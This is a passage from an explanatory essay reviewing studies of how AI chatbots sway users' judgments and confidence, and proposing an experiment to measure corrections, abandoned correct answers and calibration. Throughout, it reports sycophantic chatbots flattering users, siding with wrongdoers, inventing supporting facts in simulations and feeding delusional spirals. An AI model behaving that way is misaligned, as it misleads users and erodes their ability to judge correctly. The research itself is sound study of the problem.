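Marcoccia and colleagues built on the puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people keep thinking and hand over part of the work, as when they use a calculator.

Across the three experiments, 1,372 people worked on seven puzzles. The researchers set the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, to be wrong on a random selection of them. In the first experiment, people who consulted it accepted 92.7% of its right answers and about 80% of its wrong ones.

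Across all three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, and rejected it but got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time. Shaw and Nave call the 73% surrender and the 20% offloading. A 30-second time limit raised the surrender rate to about 80%, while payment combined with feedback on each answer lowered it to 58%.

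The 73% probably overstates how often people stopped thinking. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones people tend to reach on their own, and participants without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong in the first experiment. Some participants must have reached the tempting answer themselves and found that the chatbot agreed. Others may have checked its explanation and found it convincing. The data can't distinguish these cases from those in which people accepted the answer without thinking.

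Comparing groups, as with the film questions, gives a safer estimate. In the first experiment, people solved about 46% of the puzzles without the chatbot but only 32% when they had a chatbot set to be wrong, so they lost at least 14 of every 46 correct solutions, or nearly a third. That is a smaller share than in the film studies, perhaps because people consulted the chatbot on only about half of the puzzles and could check an answer by working it out, which isn't possible for a detail like the color of a uniform.

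The same difference may explain why payment seems to have had a larger effect in the puzzle experiments than in the film studies. In the third puzzle experiment, among people who used the chatbot at least twice, payment and feedback together raised accuracy from 27% to 41% on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. Feedback may have contributed to that increase, and participants in the film studies received none.

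Shaw and Nave did not record "I don't know" as an outcome, so their experiments can't show whether people stopped saying it. They do show the same problem with confidence. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle. When the chatbot was available, their confidence averaged 82% and did not clearly depend on whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong. Yet they solved 74% of the puzzles when it was set to be right and 38% when it was set to be wrong.

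### Whether it was a mistake to trust the AI

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was almost always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Whether relying on an adviser is sensible depends on what a person has reason to believe about it, and most people are used to assistants that usually answer factual questions correctly. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system that performs better than you do can be the best policy.

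Newer models do much better on the same questions. In July 2026, the researchers put all six to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. By their own answer key, GPT-5.5 and Gemini each got five right, missing only the car that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Someone who copied GPT-5.5's answers would have got 83% right, compared with about 28% for people working alone. Confidence of 76% would then have been slightly too low, and answering would usually have been better than saying "I don't know".

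Six questions are too few to measure any model's accuracy, and nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right. Some participants also had reason to be suspicious, because anyone who had seen the film could have noticed that one stock answer named Monica Bellucci as the actress who plays Monica instead of Paola Cortellesi.

The risk is greatest on questions where an assistant is much less reliable than usual, because people may trust it as much as they do on other questions. An assistant that has been right about every film a woman has asked about may have no information about a train's platform change announced five minutes ago. If a stranger asks her which platform the train leaves from, she would still do better to say that she doesn't know.

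## What ordinary conversations with assistants show

Laboratory experiments can't show how often assistants undermine users' correct judgments in everyday life. Finding out would require examining real conversations, which companies mostly keep private.

Anthropic has published one large study of this kind. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed about 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation could "disempower" the user, which could happen in three ways:

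- Reality distortion gives the user false beliefs about facts, including what other people are thinking.
- Value-judgment distortion replaces the user's own sense of what is right or important with the AI's. For example, a woman might repeatedly ask Claude whether she is a bad daughter and accept its verdict.
- Action distortion leads the user to do things that don't fit her values, such as sending her partner a message that Claude wrote and she doesn't mean.

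### How the study classified conversations

To protect privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out those with little relevance, such as most coding help, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Finally, a tool called Clio grouped similar conversations and summarized each group without identifying anyone.

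Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value-judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one moderate or severe rating, compared with about 5% of those about health or society and less than 1% of those about software development.

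The rates of severe cases are uncertain because such cases are so rare. A person rated 50 conversations to check Opus, the classifier, which gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. But the researchers had deliberately included many severe cases among the 50, so this check can't show how often Opus wrongly flags an ordinary conversation. If Opus wrongly rated 1 in 2,600 conversations severe for reality distortion, half of the conversations it rated severe would be mistakes.

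To look for a trend, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations in which users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate and severe ratings became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out shortly before then, but the increase was gradual, and the researchers can't say what caused it. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude, or different people may have started giving feedback.

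Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations rated moderate or severe. They did so less often than average when they seemed to have acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave a thumbs up more often than average, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A user whom Claude talked out of a true belief might also give a thumbs up, thinking Claude had corrected them.

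### Whether the classifier would notice a correct user

Suppose a man correctly says that his employer stopped paying into his pension in March, and Claude tells him that he must have misread his payslip. Sharma and colleagues define reality distortion broadly enough to include this, but Opus would probably fail to detect it.

Opus's instructions are mostly about an AI that agrees with false beliefs or fails to challenge them. An AI that "corrects misunderstandings" gets the rating "none". Opus can't see the payslip, so Claude's reply would look like a correction.

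Opus might also miss the case if the man objected. The instructions list a user who tells the AI that something doesn't seem right as an example of a "none" rating, because this suggests he is still thinking for himself. If the man objected and then gave in, Opus could still flag the conversation, but only if it recognized that Claude was wrong. The instructions also exclude wrong calculations, so an assistant that got a restaurant bill wrong wouldn't count.

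The published rates would include some ways of undermining a correct user, because Opus was supposed to flag made-up information and overconfident claims about a user's state of mind, such as "You're mentally fried." However, the rates don't separate these cases from the much more common ones in which Claude agreed too readily.

Opus may also share Claude's mistakes. If neither model knew about a recent event, Opus might rate Claude's denial of it as accurate and a confirmation as support for a delusion. Similarly, the instructions class telling a user that a neighbor could well be spying on him through his television as moderate distortion. That is sensible in most cases, but a few people really are under surveillance, and an assistant that doubted all of them would get a good rating.

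The researchers call what they measured distortion "potential" because they didn't know what users believed before or after a conversation. A user may have held a false belief for years, or may have ignored what Claude told her. So the rate of 1 in 1,300 is not the share of conversations in which Claude misled someone.

The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user writing "you've opened my eyes". They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret taking Claude's advice may never tell it.

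In some of the action cases, users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". These cases are the closest the study comes to showing people giving up a correct judgment, but their intuition wasn't necessarily right, because almost any alternative looks better after a message goes badly.

In about 1 in 3,900 conversations in the study, users treated Claude as an authority to an extreme degree, for example by promising to submit to its wisdom. The study looked at conversations individually, so it doesn't show whether Claude had weakened these users' self-trust or whether they had little to begin with.

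We therefore can't infer from the study how often Claude undermines users who are correct, because that error could be common or rare even when the rate of reality distortion is low.

### Agreement that makes people too sure

There is much better evidence about the opposite error, in which an assistant agrees with someone who is wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models. In response to general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's actions or plans 39% of the time, while the models averaged about 87%. The Decoder reports that even the least agreeable model was 38 percentage points above the human rate. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models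 sided with them 51% of the time.

In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those with the endorsing chatbot were more certain that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends, and they trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

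Some of that one-point gap could come from the disapproving chatbot making people less sure of themselves, rather than from inflated confidence. The experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because the researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody checked who had been right in these 800 conflicts, but some of the people who became less sure had probably behaved well.

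Two other experiments avoid part of this problem. Participants imagined being a Reddit poster whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so there was at least an outside opinion that they should be less sure. The gaps were larger, at about 2 and 1.5 points.

Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It's people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes a later experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings. People liked the agreeable chatbot more but felt they had learned more from the challenging one. The default chatbot had much the same effect as the agreeable one, which suggests that people who bring such problems to an assistant will usually get agreement.

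### Delusional spirals

Repeated agreement from a chatbot might turn a suspicion into a firm false belief. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) explored this using a computer simulation with no human participants.

The simulated user starts out undecided about a question such as whether vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, she tells the chatbot which view she leans toward. The chatbot has two relevant facts and mentions one. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, while a sycophantic one says whatever best supports the view she has just expressed, inventing something if necessary. She then updates her belief by Bayes' theorem, assuming the chatbot is impartial.

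The researchers defined a catastrophic spiral as a user becoming at least 99% confident in the false view. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened to half of the users whose chatbot was sycophantic in every round. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in a tenth of rounds caused more spirals than an impartial one.

Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts helped but didn't solve the problem. When the user expresses the false view, an impartial chatbot gives her a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of its two facts supports that view, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). So she mostly gets evidence for the false view, even though every fact is true.

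Telling the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also reduced spirals. When the chatbot was very sycophantic, she usually worked this out and stopped relying on it. She then stayed close to 50% confident, so she avoided the false belief but didn't learn the true one, though a real person would have other sources to consult.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages.

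The researchers found some sign of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. However, they counted summarizing what the user had said as a sign, and a good listener does that too. They also studied only people who showed signs of delusion, with no comparison group. The logs therefore don't show how common spirals are, or whether agreement caused them.

### One assistant, two errors

An assistant can make both errors in the same reply. People with a false belief sometimes have correct doubts about it. Chandra and colleagues mention the well-known cases of Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiraling. Moore and colleagues found that chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against a user's theory. A chatbot that does this inflates the user's confidence in the theory and undermines their correct doubts about it.

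The two errors can also occur in different conversations because the assistant often can't tell who is right. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a model that gives in to a false claim is giving too much weight to new information. They gave four recent models exam questions, along with a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models often adopted the wrong answer when the claim came from the user, and did so more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert. Telling the models that the user would never see the answer made little difference, which suggests that pleasing the user wasn't the only cause.

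If this is right, sycophancy and stubbornness both depend on how much weight an assistant gives to what a user says. As that weight increases, the assistant accepts more of the user's false claims and disputes fewer of her true ones. An assistant in between will make some errors of both kinds.

Claude Sonnet 5 adopted users' suggestions 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21%, but this gap doesn't by itself show that Opus 5 is much less sycophantic. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Opus 5 also adopted only 27% of the same suggestions when they came from a source described as trustworthy, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98%.

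### The cost of adding disagreement

The obvious remedy for sycophancy is to make assistants disagree more. Lee describes a simulation from Georgia Tech in which an instruction not to simply agree led to 73.8% fewer replies that went along with delusions. That figure doesn't measure how the instruction would affect users whose claims are true.

Suppose that an assistant and its users initially disagree 1,000 times, and that the assistant gives in equally often whether the user is right or wrong. When it gives in, users keep their answers. When it holds firm, a fifth of the correct users abandon their answers and two fifths of the mistaken ones are put right, roughly the minimum rates implied by the quiz experiment with paid persuaders. If developers reduce how often it gives in from 78% to 21%, the results are:

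| Users right in | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of disagreements | Rises from 13 to 47 | Rises from 62 to 221 |
| 70% of disagreements | Rises from 31 to 111 | Rises from 26 to 95 |

The abandonment rate rises from about 4% to 16% in both rows. The change is still worth making in the first row, because it fixes far more answers than it spoils, but it does more harm than good in the second. The harm and benefit are equal when users are right in two thirds of disagreements. Users might well be right more often than that about their own memories, feelings or something that happened this morning.

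Attempts to reduce sycophancy have had similar side effects on models. Shapira and colleagues found that instructions to resist users' suggestions also made models less likely to accept claims from reliable sources, even though the instructions mentioned only users. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that methods for stopping models from giving in to unsupported pressure often made them worse at responding to evidence, partly because the two behaviors seem to rely on overlapping parts of the model. These studies measured models' answers, so any effect on people is an inference.

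However, training can ease the trade-off between resisting users' false suggestions and accepting their correct ones. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested three older models on 1,000 questions they had got wrong, with a user tentatively suggesting the right answer. Models trained only to be skeptical of users tended to reject these corrections. Models trained to reason about the suggestions accepted between 65% and 80% of the corrections, while still resisting false ones.

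Longer answers may also help. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when models have to reply briefly, anything that stops them from caving in to users also stops them from correcting their own mistakes. When they have room to reason, preventing one no longer prevents the other, and pushback from users leads models to correct mistakes more often than to cave in.

Users can also help an assistant recognize that they are right. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, a user's report that a lookup tool had returned an answer swayed most models nearly as much as the tool's own output did. The man with the pension might do better to quote the figures on his payslip than to repeat that he is sure. But a mistaken user can quote a source too, and the models in these tests could not check whether the lookup had happened.

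## A test of a model's net effect on users' calibration

Developers who make an assistant disagree more often need to know how many of its users' mistakes it corrects, how many correct answers it leads them to abandon, and how their confidence changes. An experiment can measure all three. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measuring overreliance should become central to research on language models, and researchers have already tried most parts of a suitable experiment separately.

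### The order of the study

As in other judge-adviser experiments, participants would answer each question alone, discuss it with the assistant and answer again, rating their confidence both times. A week or more later, they would answer the same questions and some new ones on the same subjects, without help.

For questions with two options, the confidence scale should run from 50% to 100%, so that nobody uses 0% to mean a guess.

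The delayed test shows whether people who gave up a correct answer have gone back to it. The new questions, which the assistant never commented on, come closer to measuring self-trust. If people who used the assistant answer them just as accurately but with less confidence, they have probably come to doubt themselves more generally. A shift in confidence can outlast the AI's help within a single session, which is a reason to check for one after a week.

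### Comparison groups

One group should reconsider its answers without an AI, for as long as the other group spends with the assistant. If 2% of the first group's correct answers become wrong and 10% of the second group's do, the assistant accounts for about 8 of those 10 percentage points.

Asking people for a first answer may itself change how they use an assistant. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) studied this in *ChatBench*, using MMLU, a set of exam questions that developers often use to test language models. In their main study, 650 people answered mathematics, physics or moral reasoning questions, some alone and others with a chatbot. The chatbot ran on either GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. Some participants tried each question themselves before using the chatbot, while others went straight to it.

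On its own, GPT-4o averaged 25 points higher than Llama. The gap was only 9 points when people went straight to the assistant, and 5 points when they answered first. A study that always asks for a first answer may therefore understate the difference between two models. Adding a group that goes straight to the assistant would let researchers measure the understatement, but they could not calculate an abandonment rate for that group because it gives no first answers.

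The same experiment shows why exam scores can't replace a test with people. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and the accuracy of people who used it was only about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculated that it would have been at least 0.88 if the two accuracies had really been the same. Users sometimes described a question less clearly than an exam does, and they sometimes noticed a model's mistakes. Participants rated their confidence before they tried each question, so the study can't show whether they were too sure of their answers.

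Another group could use a search engine, as many people would without an assistant. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience some very hard problems. Some could use language models, and others could use only the rest of the internet. The researchers recorded participants' best guesses and confidence at intervals. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and participants with access were more confident throughout.

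Both groups were badly overconfident. When people said they were 100% sure, those with language models scored about 45% and those without scored about 35%. People with language models were therefore more accurate at a given level of confidence. But they were also more confident overall, so the gap between their average confidence and average accuracy could still have been larger than the other group's.

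### Choosing the questions

A model's natural errors would reflect ordinary use better than the planted errors in many of the earlier experiments. But they need to occur on questions that people get right by themselves, or there will be few correct answers for users to abandon.

Such errors are getting hard to find. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collects 544 prompts that are easy for people but that leading models sometimes fail. In one, the model gets a picture of coffee mugs and must count the ones at the front that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to succeed consistently across related prompts.

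If a model is right 97% of the time, researchers would need about 10,000 conversations to observe 300 errors, enough to estimate an abandonment rate of 10% to within 3 or 4 points. They could save effort by collecting the model's wrong replies in advance and opening conversations with them. Participants would then see errors the model had really made, though far more often than in ordinary use.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, so a test that used only its prompts would mostly measure whether people trust their own eyes. Questions about civic information could add variety. *CIVI* (2026) reports that people got 93% of 150 such questions right, compared with 77% for the best model. But models are catching up on some older sets. The SimpleBench team has crossed out its statement that people outperform every model it has tested on its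 set of more than 200 trick questions.

Researchers can also ask about things the participant knows and the assistant doesn't. For example, they could show people a short video that the assistant can't access and then ask what color the van was. Such questions will still be useful as models improve, and they resemble everyday cases in which a user reports something she saw.

Whatever questions they use, researchers should report results separately for right and wrong replies, because they partly choose the mix. They also have to check whether the model was right in each conversation, because its answer can change. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban. They chose the questions so that a GPT-3.5 model had already answered three of each person's four correctly.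 In 72 conversations, participants ended up right although the model's earlier answer had been wrong, but in 20 of these the model supported the right answer during the conversation. Other replies may be partly right, and these need a separate category.

Accuracy can't be the standard for questions that have no agreed answer. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares chatbots' effect on people's views with that of deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses policies with one another. 4,088 Americans gave their views on policy proposals before and after a conversation with one of six models. A quarter of them discussed travel instead of the proposals, to test whether chatting with an AI changed their views even when the policies didn't come up.

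Views tended to move in the same direction as they had in the polls, but only among people who discussed the policies with the chatbot. Opinions also became slightly more spread out after these conversations, whereas they had become less spread out in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues don't claim that agreement with a poll makes a view correct, but their comparison could show when an assistant moves people in a direction that informed discussion would not.

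### Changing one phrase at a time

Two assistants differ in many ways at once, so a comparison between them can't show what a particular kind of remark does. For that, researchers should vary one phrase at random and keep the rest of the reply the same. Suppose a participant has correctly said that the van in the video was white. She might see one of these replies:

| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Plain | "The van was gray." |
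| Hedge | "I'm not sure, but the van was gray." |
| Reframing | "You mean it looked white in that light. The van was gray." |
| Remark about the user | "You seem tired. The van was gray." |

Reframing is the hardest to isolate, because restating what someone said changes the content a little. Researchers can at least keep the assistant's answer and reasons the same. They should also include a version with a neutral extra sentence, to check whether a longer reply has an effect by itself, and test each phrase with both right and wrong answers.

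It may be most useful to compare users' confidence on questions the assistant didn't discuss, since a user's doubt about her own state of mind can spread to those questions. Such effects may be small. If each person gives one answer and changes in confidence have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 700 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 3 points.

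### The measures

Besides the abandonment and repair rates, three measures capture most of what matters:

- **Confidence change on retained correct answers:** the average of second confidence minus first confidence, for answers that were right both times.
- **Weight of advice:** how far a person moved toward the adviser, as a fraction of the gap between them.
- **Brier score:** the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the person's confidence as a fraction and *y* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

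For example, if a user gives an 80% chance that the van was white, the assistant gives 10%, and she moves to 59%, she has moved 21 of the 70 points between their estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.3. This measure can't show whether she was wise to move, so researchers should average it separately for right and wrong advice. It also requires the assistant to state a probability.

The abandonment and repair rates together determine accuracy:

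accuracy after = accuracy before × (1 − abandonment rate) + (1 − accuracy before) × repair rate

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) explains that the Brier score is a "proper scoring rule", meaning that people get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting what they really believe. Someone who thinks she has a 70% chance of being right can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 50%, and about 0.27 if she says 95%. Researchers can therefore pay participants according to their Brier scores without encouraging them to exaggerate.

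### A worked example

Suppose participants give 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right. After talking to the assistant, they abandon 60 of the 600 right answers and repair 200 of the 400 wrong ones. The abandonment rate is 10%, the repair rate is 50%, and accuracy rises from 60% to 74%.

Suppose also that everyone is 70% confident in every answer beforehand and 95% confident afterward. The Brier score is then:

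before: 0.60 × 0.30² + 0.40 × 0.70² = 0.250

after: 0.74 × 0.05² + 0.26 × 0.95² = 0.2365

Participants are better informed and their score has improved, but their calibration is worse. Confidence now exceeds accuracy by 21 points, up from 10.

Both can be true because the Brier score combines several things. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) contrasts it with expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. Calibration error measures only whether confidence matches accuracy, while the Brier score also depends on how well people tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The standard way to separate the parts is:

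Brier score = miscalibration + uncertainty − discrimination

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each group of equally confident answers. Uncertainty is the share of all answers that are right multiplied by the share that are wrong. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and overall accuracy, so it is zero when every answer has the same confidence.

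| | Miscalibration | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10² = 0.0100 | 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.2400 | 0 | 0.2500 |
| After | 0.21² = 0.0441 | 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924 | 0 | 0.2365 |

Miscalibration more than quadrupled, but the gain in accuracy outweighed it. If confidence had risen only to 74%, the Brier score would have been 0.192. The score would have been better still if participants had known which answers to doubt. For instance, they might have been 90% sure of 600 answers, of which 540 were right, and 50% sure of the other 400, of which 200 were right. Accuracy would still have been 74%, but the score would have been 0.154.

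The added overconfidence could matter a great deal. A user who looks up anything she is less than 90% sure of would have checked all 1,000 answers before the conversations and none afterward. The assistant reduced the number of wrong answers from 400 to 260, but she would now act on all 260 without checking.

Now consider a more cautious assistant. Participants abandon only 30 correct answers but repair only 100 wrong ones, so accuracy rises to 67%. How the two assistants compare depends on what each does to confidence:

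| | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 0.250 |
| First assistant | 74% | 95% | 21 points | 0.237 |
| Cautious assistant, confidence unchanged | 67% | 70% | 3 points | 0.222 |
| Cautious assistant, confidence also rises | 67% | 95% | 28 points | 0.300 |

The cautious assistant has the better Brier score if it does not change users' confidence, even though its users get fewer questions right. Its lower abandonment rate is not much of an advantage by itself. When lost correct answers are weighed against repaired wrong ones, the cautious assistant does better only if each loss counts more than 3.3 times as much as a repair. With that weighting, people would do better without either assistant.

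None of these figures would show whether an assistant left people less sure of the correct answers they kept. Suppose the first assistant's users became only 55% confident in the 540 correct answers they kept and stayed 70% confident in everything else. Accuracy would still rise to 74% and the abandonment rate would still be 10%, but the Brier score would be 0.255, slightly worse than before the conversations. Measuring confidence in the retained correct answers separately would reveal the 15-point drop that made the score worse.

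### Scoring "I don't know"

People mostly decline to answer hard questions, so leaving those questions out would make people look better than they are. *ConfidenceBench*, which tests language models on questions with four options, scores a refusal as a random answer held with 25% confidence, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. The same rule would work for people. For questions with two options, the confidence would be 50% and the expected score 0.25.

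Under this rule, replacing "I don't know" with an overconfident answer makes the score worse. In the film experiment, people with AI were about 76% confident. On a four-option question, answering with that much confidence improves on a score of 0.1875 only if the answer is right at least 75% of the time.

An open question, such as which platform a train leaves from, has no obvious chance level, so it is better to count "I don't know" as a separate first answer and report how those answers change. Suppose people first say "I don't know" 200 times, and after using an assistant they give 120 right answers and 70 wrong ones, and still say "I don't know" 10 times. The change is a net benefit if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but a net harm if a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm, as it might for someone about to miss a train.

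### What before-and-after studies have found

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recorded people's answers and confidence before and after they talked with an AI. They asked 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, whether claims about the disease were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking airborne germs.

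In 448 sessions, a single adviser running on GPT-4o argued that the claim was true or that it was false, chosen at random. In another 448, two copies of the model argued for opposite sides. Participants could question the models over three rounds. The results were:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |
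| Two-sided debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |

With a single adviser, accuracy hardly changed, so people's confidence must have become a worse guide to whether they were right. By the formula above, lower accuracy explains only about 0.003 of the 0.069 rise in the Brier score. With debate, higher accuracy explains a little over half of the improvement. Even with debate, participants scored only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by saying "50%" every time. But the confidence scale started at 0, so these scores may exaggerate how badly calibrated people were.

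After talking to the single adviser, participants abandoned 31% of their correct answers and repaired 46% of their wrong ones. Participants abandoned 51% of their correct answers when the adviser argued against them. They also abandoned 10% when the adviser agreed, so a study needs a comparison group that reconsiders alone.

Debate helped mainly by reducing how often participants abandoned correct answers. Among participants with mainstream views, the abandonment rate was 13% with debate and 36% with the single adviser, while the repair rate was just over 40% with both. Among skeptical participants, final accuracy was 4.7 points higher with debate, a difference that could be due to chance.

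Rahman and colleagues ran the single-adviser sessions first and then chose 51 of the participants for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully. People in the debates were therefore more practiced and probably more careful, which confounds the comparison between the two formats.

The single adviser was also wrong about half the time, much more often than a good assistant would be. If it had been right in 90% of sessions and people had responded the same way, their accuracy would have risen from about 62% to about 79%, higher than after the debates. So these results don't show that people would be better off if every assistant argued both sides.

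The experiment by Recchia and colleagues gives another reason for caution. The half of participants who read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation ended up with a worse Brier score than the others (0.376 against 0.329), although their accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher (73% against 69%). Both Brier scores seem too high, since someone who was completely certain of every answer and right 70% of the time would score 0.30. The researchers may have used an older version of the formula that adds up the errors for both options, which doubles the result.

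People who had read both sides moved less toward the model's answer. This seems to have helped when the model was wrong, but the model was right about three quarters of the time, so they probably ended up too unsure of many correct answers. Resisting the advice did people much less harm in the study by Rahman and colleagues, where the adviser was no more accurate than a coin toss.

### Combining answers without a conversation

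A conversation might improve on a person's first answer but still fail to use some of what the person and the AI know. Researchers can check for this by comparing the final answer with one from a rule that combines the person's first answer and the AI's answer independently of the conversation.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested one such rule on 10 existing datasets, including ones on skin-cancer diagnosis and fake-video detection. Under this rule, a person and an AI answer separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides between the two answers. The rule was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all 10 datasets, by an average of about 4.5 points.

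The rule won even though it lost more correct answers. On average, the AI disagreed with people in about a third of cases, and it was right in most of those. Applying the researchers' average rates to 1,000 cases gives roughly these results:

| | Wrong first answers repaired | Correct first answers lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person sees AI advice | 71 | 26 | 45 |
| Second person breaks the tie | 149 | 69 | 80 |

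People who saw advice tended to stick to their first answer whether or not it was right. That kept their abandonment rate low but also led them to reject two thirds of the AI's valid corrections. They were less easily swayed than the students who argued with a persuasive chatbot, perhaps because most of the people who saw advice got only a brief recommendation.

One drawback of the rule is that it required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It also did worse than AI advice with explanations in 3 of Berger and colleagues' 16 comparisons. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, which people could barely do better than chance.

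Researchers who don't have a second person can use Bayes' theorem to combine the user's initial confidence with the AI's known accuracy. The result is a probability, so they can compare Brier scores here too. If users score worse after a conversation than this calculation does, the conversation has left their judgments less accurate than they could have been, even if they did better than they would have alone.

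### Helping people judge their own answers

The same study could test ways to help users, such as prompts that lead them to reconsider their confidence before they see the AI's answer. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, first tried three methods without any AI. They had 241 people predict whether others had a high income:

- One group had to say what might make their prediction wrong.
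- Another could bet up to 10 coins on each prediction.
- A third practiced on 20 extra cases, with the right answer after each one and a summary of how their confidence had compared with their accuracy.

The groups that considered the opposite, practiced with feedback, or bet were all more accurate than a control group. The first two methods also improved calibration, but betting did not clearly do so. People found considering the opposite more mentally demanding. The control group was the worst calibrated, yet its members rated their own confidence as more appropriate than members of the two best-calibrated groups rated theirs. Users therefore can't be relied on to notice when they need help.

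In a later experiment with an AI adviser, Ma and colleagues found that calibrating people's confidence made them more accurate and less likely to reject correct advice, but no less likely to end up wrong when the advice was wrong. Better calibration seems to have helped people accept corrections but not keep correct answers. The lack of improvement when advice was wrong may partly reflect how overreliance was measured, since the measure counted every wrong final answer given after wrong advice, including those from people who had been wrong to begin with. An abandonment rate would separate these people from those who gave up correct answers.

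### The ethics of planted errors

Planting errors lets researchers control how often an assistant is wrong and what it gets wrong, but it also means deliberately misleading people who agreed to help them. Researchers who rely on natural errors, by picking questions that a model usually fails, still know that many participants will hear something false, so they have the same duty to correct it.

That duty conflicts with the delayed test. If participants learn the right answers at the end of the session, the researchers can't find out whether those who abandoned a correct answer would have returned to it without help. If they don't, some people will believe something false for a week. That delay is easier to justify when the false belief is about the color of a van than when it is about medicine. One of the claims in the COVID-19 study was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospitalized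 patients, and it would be wrong to leave someone believing that for the sake of a second measurement. Researchers should also send the right answers to anyone who drops out before the delayed test.

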